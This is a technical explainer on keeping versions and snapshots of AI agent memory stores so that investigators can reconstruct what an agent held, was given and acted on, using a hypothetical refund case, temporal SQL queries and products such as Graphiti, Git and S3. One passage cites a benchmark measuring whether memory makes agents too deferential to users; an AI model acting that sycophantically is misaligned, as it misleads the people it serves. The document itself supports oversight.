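# Versioning and Snapshotting AI Agent Memory for Later Investigation

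## What agent memory is and how its past states are lost

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that reads information, calls tools and acts in a loop. Agent memory is the information the agent keeps from one session to the next, such as notes on a project, a customer's preferences or the terms of a contract. The agent keeps it in a memory store, which is any storage outside the model that the agent reads and writes across sessions.

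An agent's memory has to be stored outside the model because the model does not change as the agent works. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes a foundation model, the large general-purpose network at the core of an agent, as a stateless inference engine, meaning that it takes a prompt, returns a response, and keeps nothing between requests. During a session, the surrounding software therefore sends the conversation so far along with each new request. That text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, and it doesn't carry over to the next session. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory*, each session on the company's hosted agent service starts with a fresh context by default, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends.

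Agents also rewrite their memory as they work. This suits the agents, which mostly need current facts, but it means the live store shows only its current content. Someone who has to explain weeks later why an agent did something needs a version (the saved content of one memory after one change) or a snapshot (the saved content of a whole store at one moment), and many systems keep neither.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) coded 435 works on agents with lasting state and found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing, recovering or relinquishing it. Of these works, 269 touched on retrieval, 88 on auditing, and 27 on rolling back the effects of a bad record. They call these counts scoping estimates, not a census, but most of their search rounds targeted governance work, so the search is unlikely to explain the gap.

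### Memory files, fact stores and vector indexes

The simplest memory store is a text file, which anyone can open and read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a directory of memory files for each project, with an index called MEMORY.md and one topic file per memory. According to Anthropic, the agent records the user's role and preferences, corrections the user has made, deadlines and decisions that can't be learned from the code, and pointers to outside sources such as an issue tracker. When the agent writes a file that begins with a metadata header, Claude Code records the time of writing in that header. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set retention period but not the memory files, so a note can remain after the transcript of the conversation that produced it is gone.

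Developers who build their own agents can get the same arrangement through a tool. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design in which the model only requests a file operation (view, create, replace text, insert, delete or rename), and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer chose. The developer's code therefore determines whether old text survives a change.

A fact store breaks memory into separate statements, each a record of its own. A language model reads the conversation and pulls out items like "prefers to be contacted by email". Google Cloud's *Generate memories* describes two steps for the company's Memory Bank service. Extraction picks out information on topics that the developer has configured; consolidation then checks whether existing memories in the same scope, such as those about one user, need updating or deleting. Other fact stores link statements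 into a graph. One of these is Zep, which marks an outdated link as invalid and keeps it, as Orogat and Mansour (2026) note in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*

A vector index is a data structure that lets an agent search its memory by meaning. Each memory has an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The index finds the stored embeddings closest to the embedding of the query. An agent that searches for "can this person have their money back" may thus find a memory about refund limits that shares almost no words with the query. An investigator can't read an embedding as text, so the index is of little use to them unless it also keeps the original text or a pointer to it.

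Real systems mix these forms. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) imposes no particular structure on memory, which can be a text buffer, a key-value store, a vector database, a graph or a hybrid. Memory Bank stores separate facts and, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Memory Bank*, retrieves them by similarity search. A hybrid may store the same statement as both text and an embedding, so the text's history alone won't show what a search would have returned last month.

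### What each operation leaves behind

Appending adds a memory and leaves the others unchanged, so it preserves the most for an investigator. Mem0, a company that sells a memory service for agents, previously used an algorithm that could update or delete memories while extracting new ones, but its current algorithm only adds them. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, both facts stay in the store with their temporal context. The drawback is that outdated memories accumulate. Orogat and Mansour give the example of a store that holds both "Deadline: March 15" and "Deadline UPDATED: April 20", where a similarity search may return the March date as though it were current. An append-only store can therefore preserve every fact without showing which ones the agent saw.

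Overwriting replaces an old value with a new one. In an example from Anthropic's documentation of the memory tool, "Favorite color: green" replaces "Favorite color: blue", and the file then contains no trace of blue. The command for creating a file can also overwrite. Its reference behavior is to return an error if the file already exists, but Anthropic also allows overwriting, and the model receives a description saying that the command "creates or overwrites" a file. Vector indexes behave the same way. Pinecone is a commercial vector database, and its documentation page *Upsert records* warns that a new value for an existing record ID overwrites the previous one. A last-modified time helps only a little, since it dates the newest text but doesn't show what came before. Orogat and Mansour write that in-place updates "destroy the evidence chain", which is true unless the store saves the old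 content elsewhere. According to Anthropic, a normal read on its hosted service returns only the latest text, but every change also creates an immutable version.

Consolidation is merging, summarizing or replacing memories, usually by a language model. It does more damage than overwriting in one respect, because the new text may not correspond to any single old memory. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) warns that consolidation can lose details, temporal order, or conditions that later tasks need. An investigation of a refund or a payment tends to depend on temporal order and conditions. Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm* describes the company's older design, in which one pass of a language model proposed facts and another reconciled them with the existing memories. It reports that overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletes sometimes removed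 facts that mattered later. Consolidation can also discard evidence without any explicit deletion, as *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out, in which case an investigator who searches a log for delete commands would find none.

These losses are avoidable. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a consolidation feature in which the model reads an existing store and up to 100 past session transcripts, merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and writes the result to a new store, leaving the original unchanged. The original lasts only as long as someone keeps it, though, and when a store is filling up, Anthropic advises switching sessions to the new store and then archiving or deleting the original.

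Expiry removes memories by rule. Memory Bank lets developers set a time to live, after which the service deletes a memory automatically. Anthropic advises developers who use its memory tool to delete files that no one has accessed for a long time. Age is a poor guide to which memories will matter. In an illustration by Orogat and Mansour, a store that evicts old entries loses a project deadline but keeps a note about lunch preferences. An investigator who knows the expiry setting and the date a memory was written can work out when it must have been deleted, but not what it contained.

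Asking an agent to forget something may not delete all of it, or any of it. Ding and colleagues observe that forgetting often edits one representation of a record while summaries and embeddings derived from it survive. Those leftovers are a privacy failure, but they are also sometimes the only remaining evidence. For most of the memory systems that *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested, the request changed nothing in the store; the simplest design, which had no way to delete, stored the request as another memory. A transcript in which a user asks the agent to forget something is therefore not evidence that the memory was deleted.

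Developers have a good reason to get rid of old values because they mislead agents. Li and Li (2026) measured this in *What Should an Agent Forget?*. Their system files facts by subject and relation and, when a question concerns the present, hides any fact that a newer one has replaced. It answered 93.59% of 78 questions about updated knowledge correctly, but accuracy fell to 60.26% when they switched the hiding off. The system never deletes the source observations, and it can bring back a replaced fact to answer a question about the past. Developers can therefore keep old facts out of answers about the present without destroying them.

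### A refund on 10 June

A hypothetical customer-service agent has a memory store that keeps no versions. On 1 June it stores the sentence "this customer may be refunded up to $500". On 5 June the limit in the customer's contract drops to $50, but the memory stays the same. On 10 June at 14:32 the agent refunds the customer $480. At 16:10 that day a write to the store replaces the remembered limit with "$50".

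| Moment | Event | Limit in the contract | Limit in the memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | The agent stores the limit | $500 | $500 |
| 5 June | The contract limit drops | $50 | $500 |
| 10 June, 14:32 | The agent refunds $480 | $50 | $500 |
| 10 June, 16:10 | A write replaces the remembered limit | $50 | $50 |

The store did not hold the $50 limit at 14:32, but an investigator who opens the live memory in July finds that limit beside a refund of $480 and wrongly concludes that the agent ignored a limit it knew. This mistake leads to the wrong repair. If an agent breaks limits it knows, its operator should restrict what it can do. In this case, a contract changed on 5 June and the store didn't reflect the change for five days, so the operator needs to fix how contract changes reach the store.

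From a last-modified time of 16:10, the investigator could have learned that the text was newer than the refund, but not what it had replaced. If the 16:10 write had been an append, the store would still contain both limits. If it had been a consolidation, the store might now contain something like "refund limit for this customer is low, check before paying", and nobody could recover either number from that. The table's two right-hand columns, which differ at the time of the refund, also correspond to a distinction in database research between valid time (when a statement was true in the world) and transaction time (when a store held it).

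### What "the agent believed" means

Ding and colleagues want an agent's records to show "what it knew, when it knew it, why it acted". "Knew" and "believed" are slippery words for a piece of software, and an investigator needs a meaning that records can settle. The formal description of an agent by Hu and colleagues supplies one. Leaving out their indexes for time and for multiple agents, it comes to two equations:

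*m* = *R*(*M*, *o*, *Q*)

*a* = *π*(*o*, *m*, *Q*)

*M* is the whole state of memory at the moment of acting, *o* is what the agent observes, and *Q* is the task. The retrieval procedure *R* selects some memory content *m*. The policy *π*, which is how the model turns inputs into actions, then produces the action *a*. *M* does not appear in the second equation, so memory affects the action only through what retrieval returns.

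Held memory is *M*, everything in the store at that moment. Given memory is *m*, the part that reached the model. Influential memory is any part of *m* whose removal or replacement would have changed what the agent did or made that action less likely. "The agent believed the limit was $500" is then shorthand for one of three claims about the $500 memory: that the store held it, that the model received it, or that it influenced the refund. A careful investigator will specify which claim is meant. None of them is about the model's inner states.

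An agent's memory store often holds information that the model is not given. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, and the agent opens topic files only when it needs them. A refund limit on line 240 of that file would be in the store but missing from the model's input. *MemAudit* (2026) compared a full dump of each store with the results of normal retrieval and found that the store often contained evidence that the system's own search could not retrieve.

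A memory supplied to a model may have no effect on its answer. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) tests for this by comparing a model's answers with and without the retrieved memories, then using a second model to classify the effect as beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory makes agents too deferential to users, 61–62% of the errors across three memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) is closer to the refund example because its agents must use memory to fill in the parameters of tool calls. It counts "retrieved-but-unused" as a separate type of failure, which becomes more common as memory systems improve, although failure to retrieve the evidence remains the largest category. These benchmarks use deliberately hard cases, so their percentages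 don't carry over to ordinary work, but they do show that you can't infer that a memory influenced the agent just because it was in the store.

For the refund, a saved version would establish only that the store held "$500" at 14:32. To show that the model received the sentence, the investigator needs a read record, a log entry showing which versions of which memories the agent was given and when. Showing that the memory influenced the refund is harder still. A refund of $480 fits under a $500 limit, but the figure may have come from the customer's complaint, and the agent might have paid it without consulting any limit.

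## Querying stored facts as of a past moment

An as-of query retrieves data as a store held it at a stated past moment, such as the refund limit recorded for a customer on 10 June at 14:32. Financial and insurance databases have had to support such queries for years, and the methods database researchers developed for them apply to agent memory with few changes.

### Transaction time and valid time

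A temporal database stores each fact with its valid time (when it was true in the world), its transaction time (when the database held it), or both. *Temporal Databases* (2019), a slide deck from the PostgreSQL conference PGCon, describes valid time as the history of the thing and transaction time as the history of the database. Users can edit valid time, for example when they learn that a contract changed earlier than they thought. The database software assigns transaction time, which is immutable.

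In 1992, the computer scientist Richard Snodgrass, who uses the terms "valid time" and "transaction time", proposed that the database community extend SQL, the standard query language, to handle time. According to a University of Arizona history of the effort, disagreements within the international standards committee ended the project in 2001, but many of its ideas returned in SQL:2011, the 2011 edition of the standard. SQL:2011 uses "application time" for valid time and "system time" for transaction time, while IBM's DB2 database uses "business time" and "system time".

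DB2 supports both valid time and transaction time, while Microsoft SQL Server 2016 added versioned tables for transaction time only. Oracle has offered queries on past transaction-time states since 2001, but its early versions could reach back only as far as their temporary undo data survived. Before relying on such a feature, an investigator should check how far back the stored history goes.

In the refund example, a store with both kinds of time would hold three rows after the correction at 16:10 on 10 June:

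| Limit | Valid period | Transaction period |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | [1 June, no end) | [1 June, 10 June 16:10) |
| $500 | [1 June, 5 June) | [10 June 16:10, no end) |
| $50 | [5 June, no end) | [10 June 16:10, no end) |

The top row is what the store held until 16:10, a $500 limit with no known end. The correction closed that row's transaction period but changed nothing else in it. It then added one row for the $500 limit, valid only before 5 June, and another for the $50 limit that followed.

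These periods are half-open intervals, with a square bracket to include the start and a round bracket to exclude the end. So at exactly 16:10:00, the original row has ended and the two new ones have begun. If periods included both ends, a query for that instant would return the old and new limits together. If they excluded both, it would return nothing.

The SQL below assumes a table called `refund_limit` that holds the date 31 December 9999 wherever a period has no end yet. This query returns the limit that the store held at the time of the refund:

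```sql
SELECT amount
FROM   refund_limit
WHERE  customer_id = 4417
  AND  valid_from <= TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00'
  AND  valid_to   >  TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00'
  AND  tx_from    <= TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00'
  AND  tx_to      >  TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00';
-- result: 500
```

To find what the limit really was at 14:32, going by everything the store holds today, the investigator keeps the valid-time conditions and moves the transaction-time conditions to the present:

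```sql
SELECT amount
FROM   refund_limit
WHERE  customer_id = 4417
  AND  valid_from <= TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00'
  AND  valid_to   >  TIMESTAMP '2026-06-10 14:32:00'
  AND  tx_from    <= CURRENT_TIMESTAMP
  AND  tx_to      >  CURRENT_TIMESTAMP;
-- result: 50
```

When the database versions a table itself under SQL:2011, a query can use `FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF` followed by a timestamp instead of the two transaction-time conditions.

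The results differ, so the memory was out of date when the agent acted. *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks*, a tianpan.co blog post with a similar refund case, notes that when a store overwrites old values, an investigator can't tell whether the agent acted before or after the correction, or whether the correct value was already available somewhere upstream. The two queries establish the order of events but reveal less about availability. The $50 row's valid period starts on 5 June and its transaction period starts on 10 June, which gives the length of the delay but not when the new contract first reached a system the agent could have read.

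A store with valid time alone would shorten the $500 row to end on 5 June, add the $50 row, and keep no record that it still showed the $500 limit as current on 10 June. Its history would lead to the same false conclusion as the live memory. A store with transaction time alone would correctly return $500 for 14:32, but it couldn't show whether the contract had changed by then. If the contract had changed only at 16:10, the refund was proper. A team that can keep only one should keep transaction time, because the date of the contract change can be found in the contract's paperwork, while there may be no other record of what the store held.

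### Changes, corrections and exceptions

How a write should handle the old rows depends on why the new value differs. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where a newer state replaces an older one, cases where a user corrects a mistake, and cases where statements seem to conflict but each holds in its own context. They warn against letting the newest statement win in all three cases.

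If the contract limit had been $50 all along and someone had mistyped it as $500 on 1 June, the store should have a single current row, $50 valid from 1 June. Both queries about 10 June would return the same results as before, but a query about a $300 refund on 3 June would return a different one. That refund was within the limit if the contract changed on 5 June, but over it if $500 was a typing error. If the contract allows $500 for damaged goods and $50 for late deliveries, the store should close neither row.

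An agent memory can store both valid and transaction time and still get this step partly wrong. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (Niksarli and Baheti, 2026) describes a store that gives each memory a permanent identity and a chain of versions, each with half-open valid and transaction periods. Its filter makes the same four comparisons as the SQL above, plus a test for periods that have no end. When the agent updates a memory, the software closes the current version's transaction period and adds a new version. As described, it doesn't close the old version's valid period or write a row that limits the old value to the dates when it was true.

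For the refund, this means that a query about 3 June using present knowledge would find nothing, because the only current version starts on 5 June. It also means that the agent's own tool for searching the past, which filters by valid time alone, could return both the $500 and $50 versions for 10 June. An investigator who queries the database directly and sets both times would still get the right limit for 14:32.

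### Three ways to keep the history

One way to keep history is to give each row start and end times, as in the refund table. An index on the memory's ID makes it quick to look up a single fact at a single moment. A weakness of this design as evidence is that every update edits an existing row to close its transaction period. The software therefore needs permission to change past records, and a bug can corrupt them.

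An event log is an append-only list of every change to a store, in order. To rebuild a past state, software starts with an empty store and applies the changes one by one until it reaches the chosen moment. Rebuilding takes more work as the store ages. At 200 writes a day, a log gains 73,000 events a year.

Periodic snapshots put a limit on that work. The software saves the whole store from time to time, along with the log position (the number of the last event that the snapshot includes). To rebuild the state just after event *n*, it starts from the nearest earlier snapshot:

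```text
function state_at(n):
    snap  = the latest snapshot with snap.position <= n
    state = a copy of snap.memories
    for each event with snap.position < event.position <= n, in order:
        if event.type is "delete":
            remove event.memory_id from state
        else:
            state[event.memory_id] = event.new_text
    return state
```

The result should go into a separate, read-only copy, so that nobody can mistake it for the live store or write to it.

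The algorithm works only if each event contains the full text that resulted from the change. An event that reads "merge these four memories" is useless for replay, because a language model asked to merge them again may write something different. Events that record only an edit to part of a text, such as "add this line", cause a milder problem. If a snapshot's recorded position is slightly too early, replay repeats a few events that the snapshot already includes, and the line is added twice. Repeating an event that contains the full text does no harm.

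An investigator can also use snapshots to test the log, by replaying it from one snapshot to the next and comparing the result with the second snapshot. If they differ, either something changed the store without going through the log or the log has lost events, and as-of queries for the period between the two snapshots are unreliable.

### What the history costs in storage

Suppose a store holds 10,000 memories of 1 KB each and receives 200 writes a day, each replacing one memory. A full snapshot takes 10 MB, so saving one at every write takes 200 × 10 MB, or 2 GB a day. A log of the writes takes 200 × 1 KB, or 0.2 MB a day. Adding one daily snapshot to the log raises the total to 10.2 MB a day.

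| Method | New data per day | New data per year | Most events to replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot at every write | 2 GB | 730 GB | 0 |
| Log with a full snapshot every day | 10.2 MB | 3.7 GB | 200 |
| Log with a full snapshot every week | 1.6 MB | 0.6 GB | 1,400 |
| Log alone | 0.2 MB | 73 MB | every event since the store began |
| Rows with start and end times | 0.2 MB | 73 MB | 0 |

The figures exclude timestamps, IDs and indexes, which take some space, though little compared with a 1 KB text. A correction that needs two new rows, like the one in the refund example, takes twice as much storage as a simple replacement.

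More generally, for a store of size *S* with *w* writes a day of size *m* and a full snapshot every *d* days, the history grows by *S*/*d* + *wm* a day, and a query replays at most *wd* events. In this example, snapshots account for nearly all the storage used by the daily arrangement. A computer can replay 1,400 small text changes quickly, so weekly snapshots would be enough to keep queries fast. The better reason for daily snapshots is that they test the log more often.

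Copy-on-write storage avoids most of the copying that a full snapshot of an agent's memory would require. When a program changes data, the storage system writes the changed block to a new place and leaves the old block where it was. A snapshot is then a saved set of pointers, and the snapshot and the live store share every block that hasn't changed since. Git shares unchanged files between versions in a similar way.

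If blocks are 4 KB and each write replaces one data block and the two pointer blocks that lead to it, each write adds 12 KB. Taking a snapshot after each of 200 daily writes then adds about 2.4 MB a day, compared with 2 GB for full copies. A day of these snapshots takes less space than one full copy, and a query needs no replay because every write has its own snapshot.

How much space this saves depends on how the application writes its data. If it keeps all its memories in one 10 MB file and rewrites the whole file for every change, every block is new and each snapshot takes up another 10 MB. A disk fault in a shared block damages every snapshot that uses it, so it's still worth keeping a full copy on other hardware. A snapshot holds only the contents of the store, so an investigator still needs the log to find out which process made a change.

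### Why clock times mislead

The SQL queries for the refund rely on timestamps, and a correct timestamp can still give a wrong answer. Databases group writes into transactions, and under normal settings other users can't see any of a transaction's writes until it commits (becomes final). The timestamp is often from before the commit. `CURRENT_TIMESTAMP` in PostgreSQL and versioned tables in SQL Server both use the time the transaction started.

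Imagine that the correction of the refund limit had happened at almost the same time as the refund:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:31:58 | A transaction starts and writes a $50 limit, with this time as its timestamp |
| 14:32:00 | The agent reads the limit and gets $500 |
| 14:32:05 | The transaction commits |

An as-of query for 14:32:00 returns the $50 limit because its row is stamped 14:31:58, but nobody could have read that limit before 14:32:05. The investigator would again conclude that the agent ignored a limit it had, even though the store kept its full history. The timestamp here is only seven seconds too early, but a consolidation job that rewrites hundreds of memories in one transaction may run for many minutes, and every row it writes can be stamped with the start time.

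The remedy is to query by commit order. The store gives each transaction a number when it commits, and each row records the number at which it became current and the number at which it stopped being current. When the agent reads its memory, the software saves the number of the latest commit visible to that read. If that number was 8140 and the correction then committed as 8141, the query becomes:

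```sql
SELECT amount
FROM   refund_limit
WHERE  customer_id = 4417
  AND  commit_from <= 8140
  AND  commit_to   >  8140;
-- result: 500
```

An ordinary automatic counter won't work here, because databases usually assign its numbers when a program inserts a row. One transaction can take number 8140, and another can take 8141 and commit first, so the numbers, like the timestamps, don't match the commit order. A store can avoid this by sending all its writes through a single process that commits them one at a time. Alternatively, PostgreSQL can report which transactions were still unfinished when a query took its view of the data, and software can save that list with each read.

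If nobody saved such a number, the investigator can still tell which rows are doubtful. A row stamped before the read is doubtful if its transaction could still have been open during the read. If the system cuts off transactions after 60 seconds, the doubtful rows are those stamped in the minute before the read. The clocks on the agent's machine and the database may also disagree, which widens the doubtful period by the difference.

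An investigator should query the facts as they stood when the agent read them, which can be well before it acted. Claude Code loads the beginning of MEMORY.md when a session starts, so an action three hours into a session may be based on text that has since changed on disk.

After a rollback, in which someone makes an earlier version current again, a query for a past moment can return the wrong value even when every timestamp is right. *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes Kumiho, a commercial memory system in which revisions never change and movable tags such as "current" point to the revision in use. Suppose revision 1 contains $500, revision 2 contains $50, and on 12 June someone moves the "current" tag back to revision 1. A query for 13 June that picks the newest revision by timestamp returns $50, although the tag pointed to the revision containing $500.

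Kumiho records every move of a tag, so it can look up where each tag pointed at a past time *T*. Park writes the contents of the store at that time as

*B*(*τ*<sub>*T*</sub>) = ⋃<sub>*t*</sub> *φ*(*τ*<sub>*T*</sub>(*t*))

where *τ*<sub>*T*</sub>(*t*) is the revision that tag *t* pointed to at time *T* and *φ* is the content of that revision. The formula collects the content of every revision that had a tag at the time. It doesn't cover the separate flag that hides an item from the agent's searches. That flag can change too, so an investigator who wants to know what the agent could have found needs the flag's history as well.

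### How Graphiti handles a contradicted fact

Graphiti is the open-source software underneath Zep, a memory service for agents, and it records both kinds of time. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, describe how it builds its memory. It takes in a unit of raw data such as a message, which they call an episode, and stores the episode unaltered. A language model then extracts entities, such as a person or a company, and facts that connect them. Each fact becomes an edge, a link between two entities in a graph. Zep's *Facts*, part of the current documentation, lists four timestamps on each edge:

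| Field | Kind of time | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `valid_at` | Valid | When Zep infers that the fact became true |
| `invalid_at` | Valid | When Zep infers that the fact stopped being true |
| `created_at` | Transaction | When Zep created the edge |
| `expired_at` | Transaction | When Zep marked the fact as invalidated |

When a new fact arrives, a language model compares it with related facts in the graph. If the model finds a contradiction and the two facts' periods overlap, Graphiti sets the old fact's `invalid_at` to the new fact's `valid_at`, and Zep sets `expired_at` to the current time. In an example from Graphiti's *Introduction to Temporal Knowledge*, the graph receives the fact that Alice is a company's chief executive on 1 March 2025, and the fact that Bob took over on 1 January 2024 arrives on 15 March 2025. The fact about Alice stays in the graph with an `invalid_at` of 1 January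 2024 and an `expired_at` of 15 March 2025. According to a conference talk written up by AI Engineer (2026), Zep also records which episodes caused the invalidation.

If a message at 16:10 on 10 June reported that the refund limit had dropped to $50 on 5 June, the graph would hold two edges:

| Fact | `valid_at` | `invalid_at` | `created_at` | `expired_at` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit is $500 | 1 June | 5 June | 1 June | 10 June 16:10 |
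| Limit is $50 | 5 June | none | 10 June 16:10 | none |

The temporal table used three rows for the same history, while Graphiti uses two edges because it updates the old edge in place. As a result, the four-part query for 14:32 on 10 June, translated to these fields, returns nothing, because the $500 edge now ends on 5 June and the $50 edge didn't exist yet. An investigator should instead look for edges whose `created_at` is at or before 14:32 and whose `expired_at` is later or empty. They should also ignore `invalid_at` on any edge that expired after 14:32, since Graphiti may have filled it in afterwards.

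The update can destroy information too. If the original message had said that the $500 limit ran until 31 December, the edge would have had that date as its `invalid_at`, and the contradiction would have replaced it with 5 June. The method preserves the old fact and the period during which the graph treated it as current, but not every date the graph once attached to it. Graphiti's documentation therefore overstates the method when it describes it as "preserving the complete history of what the system knew and when". The raw episode would still contain the December date unless someone had deleted the episode.

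People and programs can also change the history. An application deletes a fact by deleting its edge, and Zep's *Clearing edge timestamps and replacing attributes* documents an update that clears `valid_at` and `invalid_at`. Entities have less history than facts because the only date Graphiti gives them is a creation time. Yet Rasmussen and colleagues describe software that rewrites an entity's summary when it recognizes a duplicate and includes these summaries in the text it gives the agent's model. The four timestamps therefore cover only part of what the model may have received.

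*Beyond Dialogue Time*, a 2026 paper on a rival memory design, makes another criticism of Zep, that it ignores time when it retrieves memories. Zep now tells developers they can use the validity dates for point-in-time retrieval, and Graphiti's documentation has examples that filter a search by valid time or by creation date. None of those examples filters on both `created_at` and `expired_at`, as an investigator would need to. Even that filter depends on clock times. Graphiti sets `created_at` when it processes an episode, which involves several calls to a language model, so a fact may become searchable some time after its recorded creation time.

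Valid-time dates are less reliable than transaction-time dates because a language model infers them. Zep's *How Graph Creation Works* describes a separate model pass that dates each fact, using the episode's time as a reference. If a message dated 15 May reads "Bob works at Acme", Zep infers that the fact became valid on 15 May, even if Bob has worked there for years. Zep warns that the dates don't establish that a fact is true.

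This could reverse the outcome of the refund investigation. If the message at 16:10 had said only "this customer's refund limit is $50", Zep would date the $50 limit from 16:10 on 10 June by the same rule. A query for what was true at 14:32 would then return $500, and the refund would appear to have been within the contract. The investigator would have to open the contract to find the 5 June change.

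## Keeping versions of memory files

The customer's refund limit could also be a line in a text file, such as `customers/4417.md`, which the agent edits with the same tools it uses for any other file. Such a file has no transaction periods, so another mechanism has to save copies, and what triggers a copy determines which past states are kept.

| Method | What triggers a version | Recorded author | What escapes |
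|---|---|---|---|
| Git | A commit command | Any name the committing software supplies | Text overwritten before the next commit, files nobody added |
| Hosted memory service | Each write that changes a memory | The session, user or key that wrote | Edits that never reach the service |
| Versioned storage bucket | Each upload | None beyond the storage account, without access logs | Edits between uploads, uploads while versioning is off |
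| File-system snapshot | Usually a schedule | None | Text that appears and disappears between snapshots |

### Git commits

Git is the version-control program that most software developers use. Each commit is a snapshot of every file that Git tracks in the memory store, saved with a message, an author, two dates and a pointer to the previous commit, its parent. If an agent changes a line twice before committing, Git normally keeps only the second version. New files are easy to miss because, according to Git's manual, the common shortcut `git commit -a` includes changes to tracked files but skips files that nobody has added.

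Using Git doesn't seem to make agents worse at their work. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan (2026) compared a Git repository with no memory, a markdown file, a vector database and a graph on two benchmarks. They found that Git retrieved no better than the others, and they argue for it on the grounds of auditability, history and the ability to merge two agents' memories.

A memory directory can contain a `.git` folder without a history of earlier versions, so an investigator should run `git log` before relying on it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps a `.git` folder in its memory directory only to compare the current files with a baseline, the files left by the last consolidation. According to OpenAI's *Memories* (2026), the software resets this baseline after each successful consolidation, partly so that deleted content doesn't remain in leftover Git objects.

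### Snapshots of a file system or bucket

A file-system snapshot captures a memory file no matter which program edited it, which neither Git nor an agent's own tools can guarantee. But it doesn't record who made an edit, and it can miss text that was added and removed between snapshots. If hourly snapshots at 14:00 and 15:00 both contain the $500 limit, the file could still have contained different text at 14:32. A last-modified time of 1 June in the 15:00 snapshot would make that unlikely, although software can reset those times.

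Amazon's S3 cloud storage service keeps files in containers called buckets. When a bucket has versioning switched on, overwriting a file adds a version and deleting it adds a marker, while the earlier versions remain, according to AWS's *How S3 Versioning works*. Versions can still be lost in two ways. A delete request that names a particular version removes it permanently and leaves no marker. And after someone suspends versioning, each upload gets the version ID "null" and replaces any earlier "null" version of the same file, according to AWS's *Adding objects to versioning-suspended buckets*. A version listed as "null" may therefore have replaced earlier ones.

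Tigris, a storage company, offers buckets that can return any file as it stood at a given nanosecond in the past. Tigris' *Agent Recovery* also describes forks, which are copy-on-write copies of a bucket. After an incident, the operator can fork the last good state and restart the agent there, leaving the original bucket untouched for the investigator. If the agent edits a local copy all day and uploads it once in the evening, the bucket receives only the final text, and the edits in between can't be recovered from it.

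### Claude's memory stores

Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agent service, saves a new version with each write to memory. Only redaction, which removes a version's content, can alter a saved version. A developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session when creating it but can't add or remove any later, so the session's settings show which stores it had. Each store appears to the agent as a directory under `/mnt/memory/`, and the file system rejects writes to any store the developer attached as read-only.

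Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists four kinds of writer: an agent session, an API key, a human user and a service account (an identity for a program). An investigator can therefore tell a person's correction in the web console from the agent's own edit. When an agent writes, the version records the session but not the user or key that started it, which must be looked up separately. Any program that writes through the session's directory is presumably recorded under the same session, so an edit by a script the agent ran would look like the agent's own.

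Concurrent writes can undo each other. Suppose two programs read a memory file that sets a $500 limit. One changes the limit to $50. The other, still working from the old text, adds a phone number and saves the whole file, which restores the $500 limit. To prevent this, a program can send a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the content it read along with its update. The service applies the update only if the stored text still has that hash. Otherwise, the program has to read the file again and retry. The check is optional, and Anthropic documents it for updates through the API, not for edits in the mounted directory. If a program skips the check, the overwrite still appears in the history as a $50 version followed by a $500 version from a different writer.

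The service has no restore command. To roll back, a developer retrieves an old version and writes its content back, which creates a new version. If $500 was changed to $50 and then rolled back, the history shows $500, $50, $500. The newest version before any given moment is therefore the one that was in effect, which isn't true of systems that roll back by moving a tag. The last version records who did the rollback, and its hash matches the first version's. If someone deleted the memory, the developer has to create it again, which starts a separate history, so an investigator should search by file path as well as by memory ID.

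On servers the customer runs, the directory is a copy that a worker program keeps in sync with the store. An agent there could briefly read outdated text, and two quick edits could reach the store as one version.

### Rebuilding a whole store at a past moment

Because the service keeps its history file by file, an investigator who wants the whole store at time *T* has to assemble it. Anthropic's *메모리 버전 목록 조회*, a reference page whose Korean title means "list memory versions", describes the necessary fields. Each version has a creation time, a memory ID that survives renaming and deletion, and the file's path at the time of the write. Suppose a store has this history:

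| Written | Memory ID | Operation | Path | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June, 09:00 | A | created | `/customers/4417.md` | Limit $500 |
| 2 June, 11:00 | B | created | `/drafts/returns.md` | Ask for photos |
| 4 June, 10:00 | C | created | `/promo.md` | 10% off this week |
| 8 June, 09:00 | C | deleted | `/promo.md` | none |
| 9 June, 15:00 | B | modified | `/policies/returns.md` | Ask for photos |
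| 10 June, 16:10 | A | modified | `/customers/4417.md` | Limit $50 |

The method is to take the newest version of each memory at or before *T*, leave out the memories whose newest version is a deletion, and put the rest at the paths they had then:

```text
function store_at(T):
    latest = empty map
    for each version with created_at <= T, newest first:
        if version.memory_id is not in latest:
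            latest[version.memory_id] = version

    files = empty map
    unknown = empty list
    for each version in latest:
        if version.operation is "deleted":
            skip it
        else if version.redacted_at is set:
            add version.memory_id to unknown
        else:
            files[version.path] = version.content
    return files, unknown
```

For 14:32 on 10 June, this returns two files, `/customers/4417.md` with the $500 limit and `/policies/returns.md`. For noon on 7 June it returns three, with the returns note still under `/drafts` and the promotion still present.

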